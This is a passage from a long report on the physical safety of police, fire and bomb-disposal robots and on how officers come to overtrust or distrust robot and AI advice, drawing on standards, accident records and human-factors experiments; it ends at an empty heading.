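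The formula, which first appeared in the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, is still current. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has moved it into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second comes from a different standard, ISO 13855, and DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives the same figure.

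ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and under its own rules only the cited edition applies. ISO 13855 also has a 2024 edition, which, according to the trade publication Drives and Controls, has a revised general formula and now covers separation distances that change as people and machines move. A buyer whose supplier promises compliance with "ISO 13855" should ask which edition the supplier means.

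### Where factory rules fail

The most obvious problem is that officers run, and at 3 metres per second the officer in the example would need 2.60 metres of separation instead of 1.62. Hallways are often about a metre wide, so a robot that kept either distance would have to stop whenever an officer passed it.

ISO's alternative is to limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze. Hartmann and colleagues describe separate limits for 29 body regions and for two kinds of contact: impact, where the person can recoil, and clamping, where they cannot. A robot arm that meets the limits in an open workshop may exceed them when an officer's back is against a wall. Applying the limits also requires measuring the forces of likely contacts in advance, which is difficult for an unfamiliar house.

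A stopped robot can be a hazard too. Factory workers can usually walk around one, but a firefighter who is running out of air and has to climb over a tracked robot in a dark hallway is in much more danger than if it had kept moving. One solution is to require the robot to clear doorways and stairs before stopping, unless it has to stop to avoid hitting somebody. Another is to choose a robot that a person can drag aside with its power off, and to practise doing so.

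Legged robots are hard to stop safely. Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power. A factory arm or a wheeled vehicle can usually use category 0 because it brakes or coasts to a standstill when its motors are off, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap." The usual proof of safety relies on the machine being harmless without power, while a humanoid is safe only as long as its balancing software keeps working.

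Ding and colleagues tested how far existing methods could go with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. Engineers could use these methods to assess the light curtain, the emergency stop and the safety controller, but not the robot's own response, which was to halt and stay on its feet. The onboard computer had no safety rating, and the robot might receive the stop command mid-step, with only one foot on the ground. The G1 also had a laser sensor that stopped it in front of obstacles, but they left this out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was. Police robot dogs rely on this sort of onboard sensing when they step around furniture.

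Four-legged robots are steadier than two-legged ones, and Boston Dynamics' Spot can sit down before its motors lose power. It could still fall on a staircase, where there may be no room to sit.

Sensors also cause problems. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, by Marvel and Norcross, describes monitoring that depends on external observer systems built into the workcell. Police cannot install scanners around a gunman's home, so the robot has to carry its own. Smoke can hide a person from a laser scanner or look like an obstacle that isn't there. Adding a second sensor helps less if it shares a battery or processor with the first, because one fault can then disable both. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about redundant sensing in general.

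The same paper describes a failure in which a robot checks that a corridor is clear and sets off, and a person then steps into the corridor. The sensors worked and the check was correct, but it was out of date. This can easily happen in a house search, because people come out of rooms. The only real protection is for the robot to keep checking and to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can currently see.

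### After the link drops

An emergency stop button in a police van relies on the same kind of radio signal as the joystick, so it does nothing if the link is dead. Many robots therefore have a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe response when no valid signal has arrived for a set time. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the humanoid stands still when the timer runs out.

A longer timer increases the minimum distance between officer and robot. Suppose the two are approaching each other as before, only the operator can see this, and the link fails just as he presses stop. A one-second timer raises the robot's effective reaction time from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The officer walks 2.72 metres and the robot covers 1.50, so the minimum distance rises from 1.62 to 4.22 metres. A shorter timer would reduce this distance but would also halt the robot at every brief dropout, and dropouts could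 be constant in a basement.

After that there are four things a robot can do.

| Response | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut power | Tracked or wheeled robots on level ground | It blocks a doorway, a walking robot falls, a flying drone drops |
| Hold position under power | Robot dogs in an open room; drones during a short break | The battery runs down, or someone seizes the robot |
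| Retreat along its route | Tunnels and basements where the signal was good a few metres back | It meets officers coming up behind it, or a door has closed |
| Continue the task | Planned flights over empty ground | It follows old instructions after people have moved |

Boston Dynamics' Spot has a retreat option that makes the robot retrace its recent path to regain lost contact. Many drones instead climb to a preset height and return to where they took off, which is sensible outdoors but sends them into the ceiling indoors.

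Holding position is probably the best default for the house search, because the robot stays where the operator last saw it and the officers behind it do not have to guess which way it will go. Retreating makes sense after a fixed delay if the supervisor has kept the route clear. Continuing is hard to justify, because the robot might enter a room that an officer has entered from the other side.

A bomb robot holding a suspicious package should never retreat automatically, because the route back leads to the bomb technicians. Bomb squads sometimes jam radio signals to stop an attacker from detonating a device remotely, which can also cut off contact with their own robot. Some robots can trail a fibre-optic cable instead of relying on radio, but the cable can snag on rubble or furniture.

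The people at the scene need to know in advance what the robot is set to do if it loses its link. If the link is lost, the operator should announce it over the radio at once, as he would announce a person with a weapon, and say what the robot will do and when.

### Making the robot safe afterwards

The robot can still be dangerous after the suspect surrenders. Bomb robots often carry a disruptor, a gun that fires water or another projectile to break apart an explosive device, and someone has to unload it before anyone works on the robot. A bullet may have damaged the battery, and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire hours later, so the robot should not go straight back into a van full of equipment. A technician should be the first to approach, after the operator has confirmed over the radio that the robot and its tools are off.

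Crews should next decontaminate the robot, because one that has driven through a chemical spill or a burnt building can carry contamination back to the station on its tracks. Firefighters wash their protective clothing for the same reason. Crews should clean the robot at the edge of the contaminated area while wearing protective equipment, then check its cameras and sensors for residue.

The robot may also have changed in ways that nobody can see. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of a camera whose mount shifts in an impact, so the robot places an obstacle farther from its path than it really is. If the collision monitor uses the same camera data, it makes the same error and approves the path. After a fall like the ones in Barnstable, a team should recalibrate the cameras. It should also measure the stopping distance again, because worn brakes or a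 heavier payload would make every separation distance in the manual too short.

The review should cover near misses as well as injuries: lost links, unexpected stops, falls, and times when someone entered the robot's zone without permission. It costs little to write these down on the day. (The robot's own event logs matter too, mostly as legal evidence.)

### What the standards cover

ISO (2025) published Part 1 of the revised ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, on 5 February 2025. Part 2, which covers finished installations, followed the same month. Both parts exclude law enforcement and military uses.

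A fire department would not gain much from applying the standard to its robots, even though the exclusions do not mention firefighting. The standard deals with industrial workplaces that keep the public out, and Part 2 also leaves out the hazards of explosive atmospheres, underground work, ionising radiation and robots that move on mobile platforms. Much of the work rescue robots are meant for involves these hazards. A department could still write individual requirements into a purchase contract. For example, it could require the supplier to state the robot's reaction time and stopping distance on dry concrete, wet tile and stairs, and then calculate separation distances from those figures itself.

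ISO is developing a standard for legged machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed yet. Even once finished, such a standard would be written for industry, so police would again have to borrow from it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Unlike an ISO standard, it is law, and manufacturers must meet it before they can sell a machine in the EU. It exempts machinery specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes. A bomb disposal robot built for police may well be exempt. Spot probably is not, because Boston Dynamics sells most of its robots to industrial customers, and firefighting robots have no such exemption. For wireless control,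 the regulation requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation, but it leaves the manufacturer to work out whether the safe response is to stop, hold or retreat.

### Known accidents

In the best documented accident with a police machine, a York Regional Police drone collided with a small Cessna that was about to land at Buttonville airport in Ontario on 10 August 2021. Nobody was injured, but the aeroplane was seriously damaged. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the drone's pilot was probably overloaded. He was flying while talking to several police units on the ground, which made it harder for him to watch the drone and hear radio calls from approaching aircraft. The collision happened even though the operation had a visual observer. A rule that one person flies while another handles the radio might have prevented it.

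The clearest case involving a ground robot occurred in July 2016, when a 300-pound Knightscope K5 security robot, privately operated, knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, and ran over his foot. His injuries were minor. Knightscope said the boy had run towards the robot. The separation formula is meant to handle this kind of behaviour, and factories avoid it by keeping children out.

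In the worst military accident, an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in October 2007. Early reports suggested a software fault, but officials later blamed a mechanical one. Because the accident involved a weapon, it is a weak guide to the risks of an unarmed robot dog.

Malfunctions are much more common than injuries. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled 10 studies of 15 models of ground robot in rescue and military use, including the World Trade Center response. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures come at a constant rate, a one-hour mission would have a 5% to 15% chance of one. Newer robots are probably more reliable, but police in Western Australia had trouble with their Spot's leg joints, so it still seems reasonable to ask sellers about field reliability.

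Researchers have at least a partial count of deaths involving factory robots. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. There appears to be no national register of injuries or near misses involving police, fire and bomb disposal robots, and no record of how many hours they operate. Without those hours, even a complete list of accidents would not show whether a robot dog is more dangerous to the officers beside it than a tracked robot, or than the police dog that either robot replaces.

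## How officers come to trust a robot's judgement too much or too little

A robot's error can get an officer hurt even if she keeps her distance from the robot. In the hypothetical house search, the software marked the back bedroom clear, the operator repeated "clear" over the radio, and the officer walked in on an armed man.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Acting on wrong machine advice is a commission error, and the operator made one if he said "clear" because the map showed that label. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an omission error. If the software had no "clear" label and only drew boxes around people, an operator who never thought about the gap behind the bed because he saw no box would have made an omission error.

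Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, an operator might dismiss a correct alert about a man behind a bed because the software mistook a coat for a person two rooms earlier.

A bad outcome does not prove that anyone trusted the robot too much or too little. If the software detects people better than the officer can, and she has no time to look for herself, relying on it is sensible even if one of its errors gets her shot. Judging whether she trusted it too much requires knowing how often it is wrong.

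### What a "clear" report is worth

Suppose each room in the house has a 10% chance of holding a person. The software misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm in 10% of empty rooms. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. Over 1,000 such rooms, the reports would come out like this:

| | Person in the room | Room empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports "clear" | 5 | 810 | 815 |
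| Software raises an alarm | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five of the 815 "clear" reports are wrong, so a room reported clear still has a 0.6% chance of holding someone. If a house has twelve independent rooms, all reported clear, the chance that at least one holds a person is 1 − (1 − 0.0061)¹², or about 7%, which is roughly one house in fourteen.

People who hide are harder to detect. If the software misses 40% of them, 40 of every 850 "clear" reports are wrong, or 4.7%, and the figure for the twelve-room house rises to about 44%. Overall accuracy would fall only from 90.5% to 87%, because most rooms are empty and the software handles those as well as before. A department that asks a supplier only for the product's overall accuracy could easily miss the difference. It needs the miss rate for people who are hiding.

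The twelve-room figures also assume that one room reveals nothing about the next. In the invented case, witnesses saw a man with a gun run into the house. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he is still inside, alone and staying in one room. Eleven rooms are then empty whether he is there or not, so they cancel out of the calculation. The twelfth produces a "clear" 5% of the time if he is in it and 90% of the time if he has left:

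(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 33%

Suppose a gunman entered a house minutes ago and a supervisor then hears twelve "clears". With a 40% miss rate, there is an 80% chance that he is still inside, so she should suspect that the software missed him before she concludes that he slipped out.

With alarms, the risk is too little trust. Only 95 of the 185 alarms in the table are correct, and a robot searching an empty twelve-room house would raise at least one false alarm 72% of the time. An operator who keeps finding coats and mannequins instead of people may well begin to ignore alarms, even though each one still means there is about a 50% chance that someone is in the room.

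### Why a good record weakens checking

At the lower miss rate, an officer who personally checks 100 rooms that the software has reported clear has a 54% chance of finding nobody in any of them. If that happens, she has good reason to think that the next check will also waste her time.

Research on other automated aids supports this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use an unreliable aid get practice in spotting its mistakes.

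With a 0.6% risk, an officer might reasonably check less often and save her attention for something else, especially if she is also listening to the radio. This becomes a problem when she learns that figure in one kind of house and applies it in another. If the role players in training stood in the middle of the room, she hasn't learned how well the software detects people who are hiding.

A second look by the operator also adds less protection than it seems to, because he checks the software using the same video and cannot see anything the camera missed. Suppose that three-quarters of the missed people in the harder case were out of shot. Even a perfect operator could then catch only the remaining quarter, which would reduce the miss rate from 40% to 30% and the risk in the twelve-room house from 44% to about 35%. The supervisor might well count the software and the operator as two separate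 confirmations.

### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on misplaced trust in a robot, which took place in an office building filled with artificial smoke. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the real purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher drove the robot, and for some volunteers he took it into the wrong room first and round in a circle twice.

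The researchers filled the hallway with smoke while the conference room door was closed, and the smoke set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot had its red lights on and its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in from another direction, along a route with exit signs.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials with worse failures. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still went that way.

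In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner (2018) reports that 27 of the 29 participants who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had seen no failure, which makes 40 of 42. Robinette told R&D World that 37 followed the robot, two waited with it, and three left through the marked exit, which makes 39.

The result is striking, but the sample is small. Even if one in five people would abandon a robot that had got lost, there would be about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) that everyone in a group of 13 kept following it. Everyone in both halves of the main experiment followed the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot's earlier mistake made people even slightly more cautious.

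It is also unclear how much of this was trust. Most volunteers noticed the robot's first mistake, but many did not notice the exit sign, so they never weighed one against the other. Some said they had seen and smelled the smoke without feeling in danger, and several attributed the whole thing to being in an experiment. Wagner, who was part of the team, thinks people in emergencies may fix on the most obvious route, which was the one the robot was pointing at. When the researchers asked volunteers whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said following it meant they had. Wagner suspects they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

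The same research group found the reverse in computer simulations. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports that a single failure significantly reduced trust in a guide robot. In the online version that Wagner describes, people had 30 seconds to get a simulated character out of a maze alive, and decisions to follow the robot dropped by 50% after one failure. Trust also fell sharply in a more realistic simulation of an office building, where the robot got lost on the way to a meeting before an emergency began. The researchers modelled the smoke experiment on that simulation.

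In the simulations, the program asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, while in the smoky hallway the robot pointed without anyone asking them. This may explain much of the difference in how people responded. A "clear" on an operator's map is more like the robot's pointing, because it appears without anyone having to decide whether to believe it.

The simulations are not evidence of algorithm aversion either. In the two-round mazes, a robot that guided people badly in the first round always did so again in the second, so the people who abandoned it were right to do so.

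### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a robot partner whose advice was worthless. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

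The robot then gave its own answer, which matched the participant's in half of the twelve trials regardless of who was right. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody learned whether any answer had been correct. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them the decision was theirs.

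In the laboratory, 135 students changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot contradicted them, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release, rounds this to a fall from about 70% to about 50%. The lower figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed with the students, which were half of the total. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. If their first answers were equally good in both halves, the robot's advice, which contained no information, still lowered their accuracy over the whole task to about 63%.

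The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the online experiment, a box-shaped machine that displayed its answers as text changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. A plain label on a tablet may therefore influence an operator about as much as a humanoid robot would.

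Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did have some reason to doubt the robot, since it contradicted them half the time and had admitted that it could be wrong. But they could no longer see the photograph, and those who gave way had rated their confidence at only about 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. It is fairly reasonable for someone who is close to guessing to adopt the answer of a partner that claims to be built for the task. The experiment shows how easily a machine can sway people who are unsure and cannot check, but it is much weaker evidence about an operator who can pan the camera back.

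People who had first answered "civilian" were less willing to change their answer than those who had first answered "enemy", which the researchers interpret as reluctance to kill by mistake. This is mildly reassuring about machine advice to shoot. It is more worrying for house searches, because a wrong "clear" persuades someone that there is no threat, and people were more willing to change their answer in that direction.

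### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to testing officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed an online task. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in this second group was 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the survey described the source as either thoroughly tested or still being tested. In some rounds, they received no advice.

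Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The researchers included only trials with AI advice from the easier rounds, in which people could check all three features against a guide.

These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with advice, right or wrong, which is close to the total of 516. For wrong-advice trials alone, the researchers' statistical model predicts an error rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did about twice as well as the public, but both rates are roughly double the headline figures.

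Cadets in the study also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1%. Calling this widespread algorithm aversion would be misleading.

Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their answer after correct advice as rejecting that advice, which seems to include people whose answer was already right. If about half of the 516 cadet trials had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine-tenths of those trials. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of those counted as rejecting the advice probably agreed with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

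The cadets' advantage has several possible explanations. They were already much better at the task in practice, where the public got only 52% of the aircraft right. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets were also volunteers from a single academy and took the survey three years after the public did. The study did not randomly assign people to military training, so it cannot show that training caused the difference.

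Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they were told the source had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they were told it had not, while the public made almost no distinction. A careful user should make this distinction if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. If an officer adjusts her trust to a supplier's claims about testing, her protection depends on how honest those claims are.

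### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | Did they learn how good it was? | How often they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | Yes, but many overlooked the exit sign | Half saw the robot get lost | 26 of 26 people |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the marked photograph had gone | No | 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, against a guide, in a few seconds | No, only their own practice scores | About 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong-advice trials |

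The percentages measure slightly different things, because some people in the aircraft study had chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave it and so had nothing to change. The gap between the last two rows is still large, and the chance to check is probably the main reason. The officer at the front door, who hears "clear" but cannot see the video, is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. The operator is closer to the cadets, at least for the parts of the room the camera reaches.

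People need feedback to adjust their trust to a robot's error rate, but police work reveals some errors more readily than others. An officer soon discovers a false alarm when she goes in and finds a coat instead of a person, but she may never discover the robot's wrong "clear" if a man stays hidden until the police leave. Over time she could come to distrust the alarms and trust the "clears", whatever their real accuracy.

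The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. In Wagner's online mazes, people were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first round when the task was an emergency than when it was a chance to earn a bonus, so danger seemed to make them think harder. But Wagner also cites research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. None of these experiments put anyone in real danger, which ethics boards would not allow.

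Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. These are studies of software that explains its advice, mostly outside policing, and online workers earn more by hurrying. Still, the pattern suggests that results from students and online workers exaggerate how easily a trained bomb technician would follow a wrong reading about a bomb.

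There seems to be no independent replication of the smoke experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, calls in-person evacuation tests daunting and says that many factors remain unexplored, so the group turned to virtual reality. The group's results have been mixed. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in earlier simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

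People have deferred to robots in experiments in other settings. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot contradicted its user's memory of when to take medicine. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's, and a fuller explanation from the robot made no significant difference. In a study that Wagner describes, a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Of the fifteen who thought it might be a bomb threat, thirteen let it in anyway.

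There is almost no evidence about serving officers, as opposed to cadets or retired officers. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested software that predicts where crime will occur, but its expert group was 12 retired Dutch police officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part. No published experiment appears to have measured how working police, firefighters or bomb technicians respond to a robot's reports when some of the reports are wrong.

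### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In two military accidents, trained crews made opposite mistakes. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery queried the jet's identification transponder and got no reply.

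The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, concluded that the transponder had probably failed. It also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

In a January 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and that Patriot units had therefore observed friendly aircraft so many times that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

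The room calculation also applies here, but with a much lower chance of a real threat. Suppose that one in every 1,000 objects on the radar is a missile, and that the software recognises every missile but mistakes one in every 200 friendly aircraft for one. It would be right 99.5% of the time but still raise about five false alarms for each real one. An operator could therefore have correctly believed that the software was nearly always right and still have been wrong to trust most of its alarms.

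The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was coming at it and had little information to check the classification against. Calling this automation bias attributes too much of the mistake to the operators' thinking. When people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because they are following their organisation's procedures, Kahn and colleagues attribute the error to those procedures rather than to individual bias.

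The crew of the USS Vincennes had better information than they acted on. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's Aegis combat system recordings that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending, and had linked it to a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

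Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's findings support a narrower claim, that the system held the correct altitude and code and people misread or misreported them. The investigators attributed this to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew expected an attack, they unconsciously fitted the data to it. That explanation doesn't require the crew to have distrusted the data because it came from a machine, and they might have misheard a human lookout in the same way.

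## Training and design that correct misplaced trust

Telling both crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner, because the Patriot crew needed a reason to doubt their screen and the crew of the Vincennes needed to look at theirs again. A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong reports without rejecting more correct ones. At a siege, it also has to be quick.

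### Judging before seeing the answer

An operator could search the video and say what he sees before the software shows its result. He then has to look carefully, and if the software disagrees, he knows that one of them is wrong. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a snap judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

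In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

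When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who first had to answer on their own, wait, or click to see it. These forcing functions raised the rate of correct choices from 8% to 27%. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

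Counting questions with right and wrong advice together, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 57%). The forced group must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%, calculated from the averages). That trade may be worth making in a house search if the extra errors are unnecessary checks of empty rooms, but it is a bad one if the operator second-guesses and dismisses correct alarms.

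Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. A department that chose its software based on operators' preferences could easily pick the wrong version.

Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of those recommendations, and they had the least effect on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging whether someone is dangerous is closer to police work than judging a plate of food, so this failure deserves more weight than its brief mention suggests.

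Expertise only partly protects people from trusting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts probably could not remember their first answers after two weeks, so the experiment shows how much advice influences professionals, but not whether having a written first answer would help them resist it.

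Waiting 30 seconds in each room would take attention and add six minutes to a twelve-room search. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a less demanding arrangement, in which people accept the machine's answer when its stated confidence passes a threshold and otherwise judge for themselves. In a house search, if the software were confident about the visible floor but had no view behind the bed, officers would accept its answer in a room they should have judged for themselves.

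### A second check that is really independent

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a stricter arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. Using more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists and predictions of rearrest, they calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI advise one person. It would need the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. They calculated these figures from pairs of past answers and did not test the arrangement in practice.

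The method gains accuracy because people are reluctant to change their first answer. When the AI advised them directly and correctly contradicted that answer, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. But people also rejected the AI's wrong answers in 80% of disagreements, compared with 47% for the tiebreaker, so the new method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

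A majority vote also gives a missed gunman and a false alarm equal weight, though a supervisor has no reason to. She could treat a room as empty only if neither the operator nor the software detects anyone, and otherwise treat it as occupied until someone has checked. This would slow the search, but a correct alarm from either one could not be outvoted.

These measures help little if everyone is watching the same video. The software misses 40% of hiding people, and even a perfect operator watching that video would only reduce this to 30%. Suppose an officer instead puts a pole camera through the bedroom window, and it misses 20% of hiding people for unrelated reasons. The software and the pole camera together would miss 8% (0.4 × 0.2).

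That figure holds only if the software and the pole camera miss people for unrelated reasons. If half of the people the software missed were inside closed wardrobes, the pole camera would miss them too, and a person or a robot with an arm would have to open the wardrobes to find them. Of every 100 people, the software and camera together would miss the 20 in wardrobes and 4 of the other 20 the software missed, a combined miss rate of 24%.

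A department might also use a second program to check the first. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which language models looked for security flaws in code with the help of notes from another program. When the notes wrongly described code as safe, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Making one model verify each note separately, then showing it which notes had failed, recovered 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been chance. The study tested software rather than officers, but it suggests giving a second program the raw video without the first program's "clear" verdict.

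### Showing confidence and blind spots

A display can also tell the operator how far to rely on a result, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI answers that began with words like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave some people a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but adding it to the explanation they already had made no significant difference.

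*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes the closest test to a police search. In it, 64 civilians and 65 military participants watched videos of two house searches, filmed in virtual reality from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead and reported at the start of each floor whether it had detected danger. It reported how certain it was in only one of the houses. Halfway through each search, it gave one piece of wrong advice.

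Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was. Civilians' trust fell less after the wrong advice if the drone had expressed uncertainty, but the researchers did not find this effect in the military group. They measured trust by questionnaire, so the results do not show whether people would have walked into fewer traps. A display that raises soldiers' trust in a drone is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before.

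A confidence figure also describes only what the camera saw. Software can report 99% confidence that nobody is visible, and be right, while a man lies behind the bed. Reporting the percentage of the room covered is not much better, because even if the camera covers 90% of the floor, a person would hide in the rest. A list of unseen places is more useful because it shows the officer where to look.

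Officers would soon ignore such a list if it set off an alert for every wardrobe and bed, since nearly every bedroom has both. According to Liu and Gao's summary of research on human operators, false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. A better display might mark unseen spaces silently on the map, leave out those too small to hold a person, and sound an alert only when an officer is about to walk past one that nobody has checked.

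### When explanations make things worse

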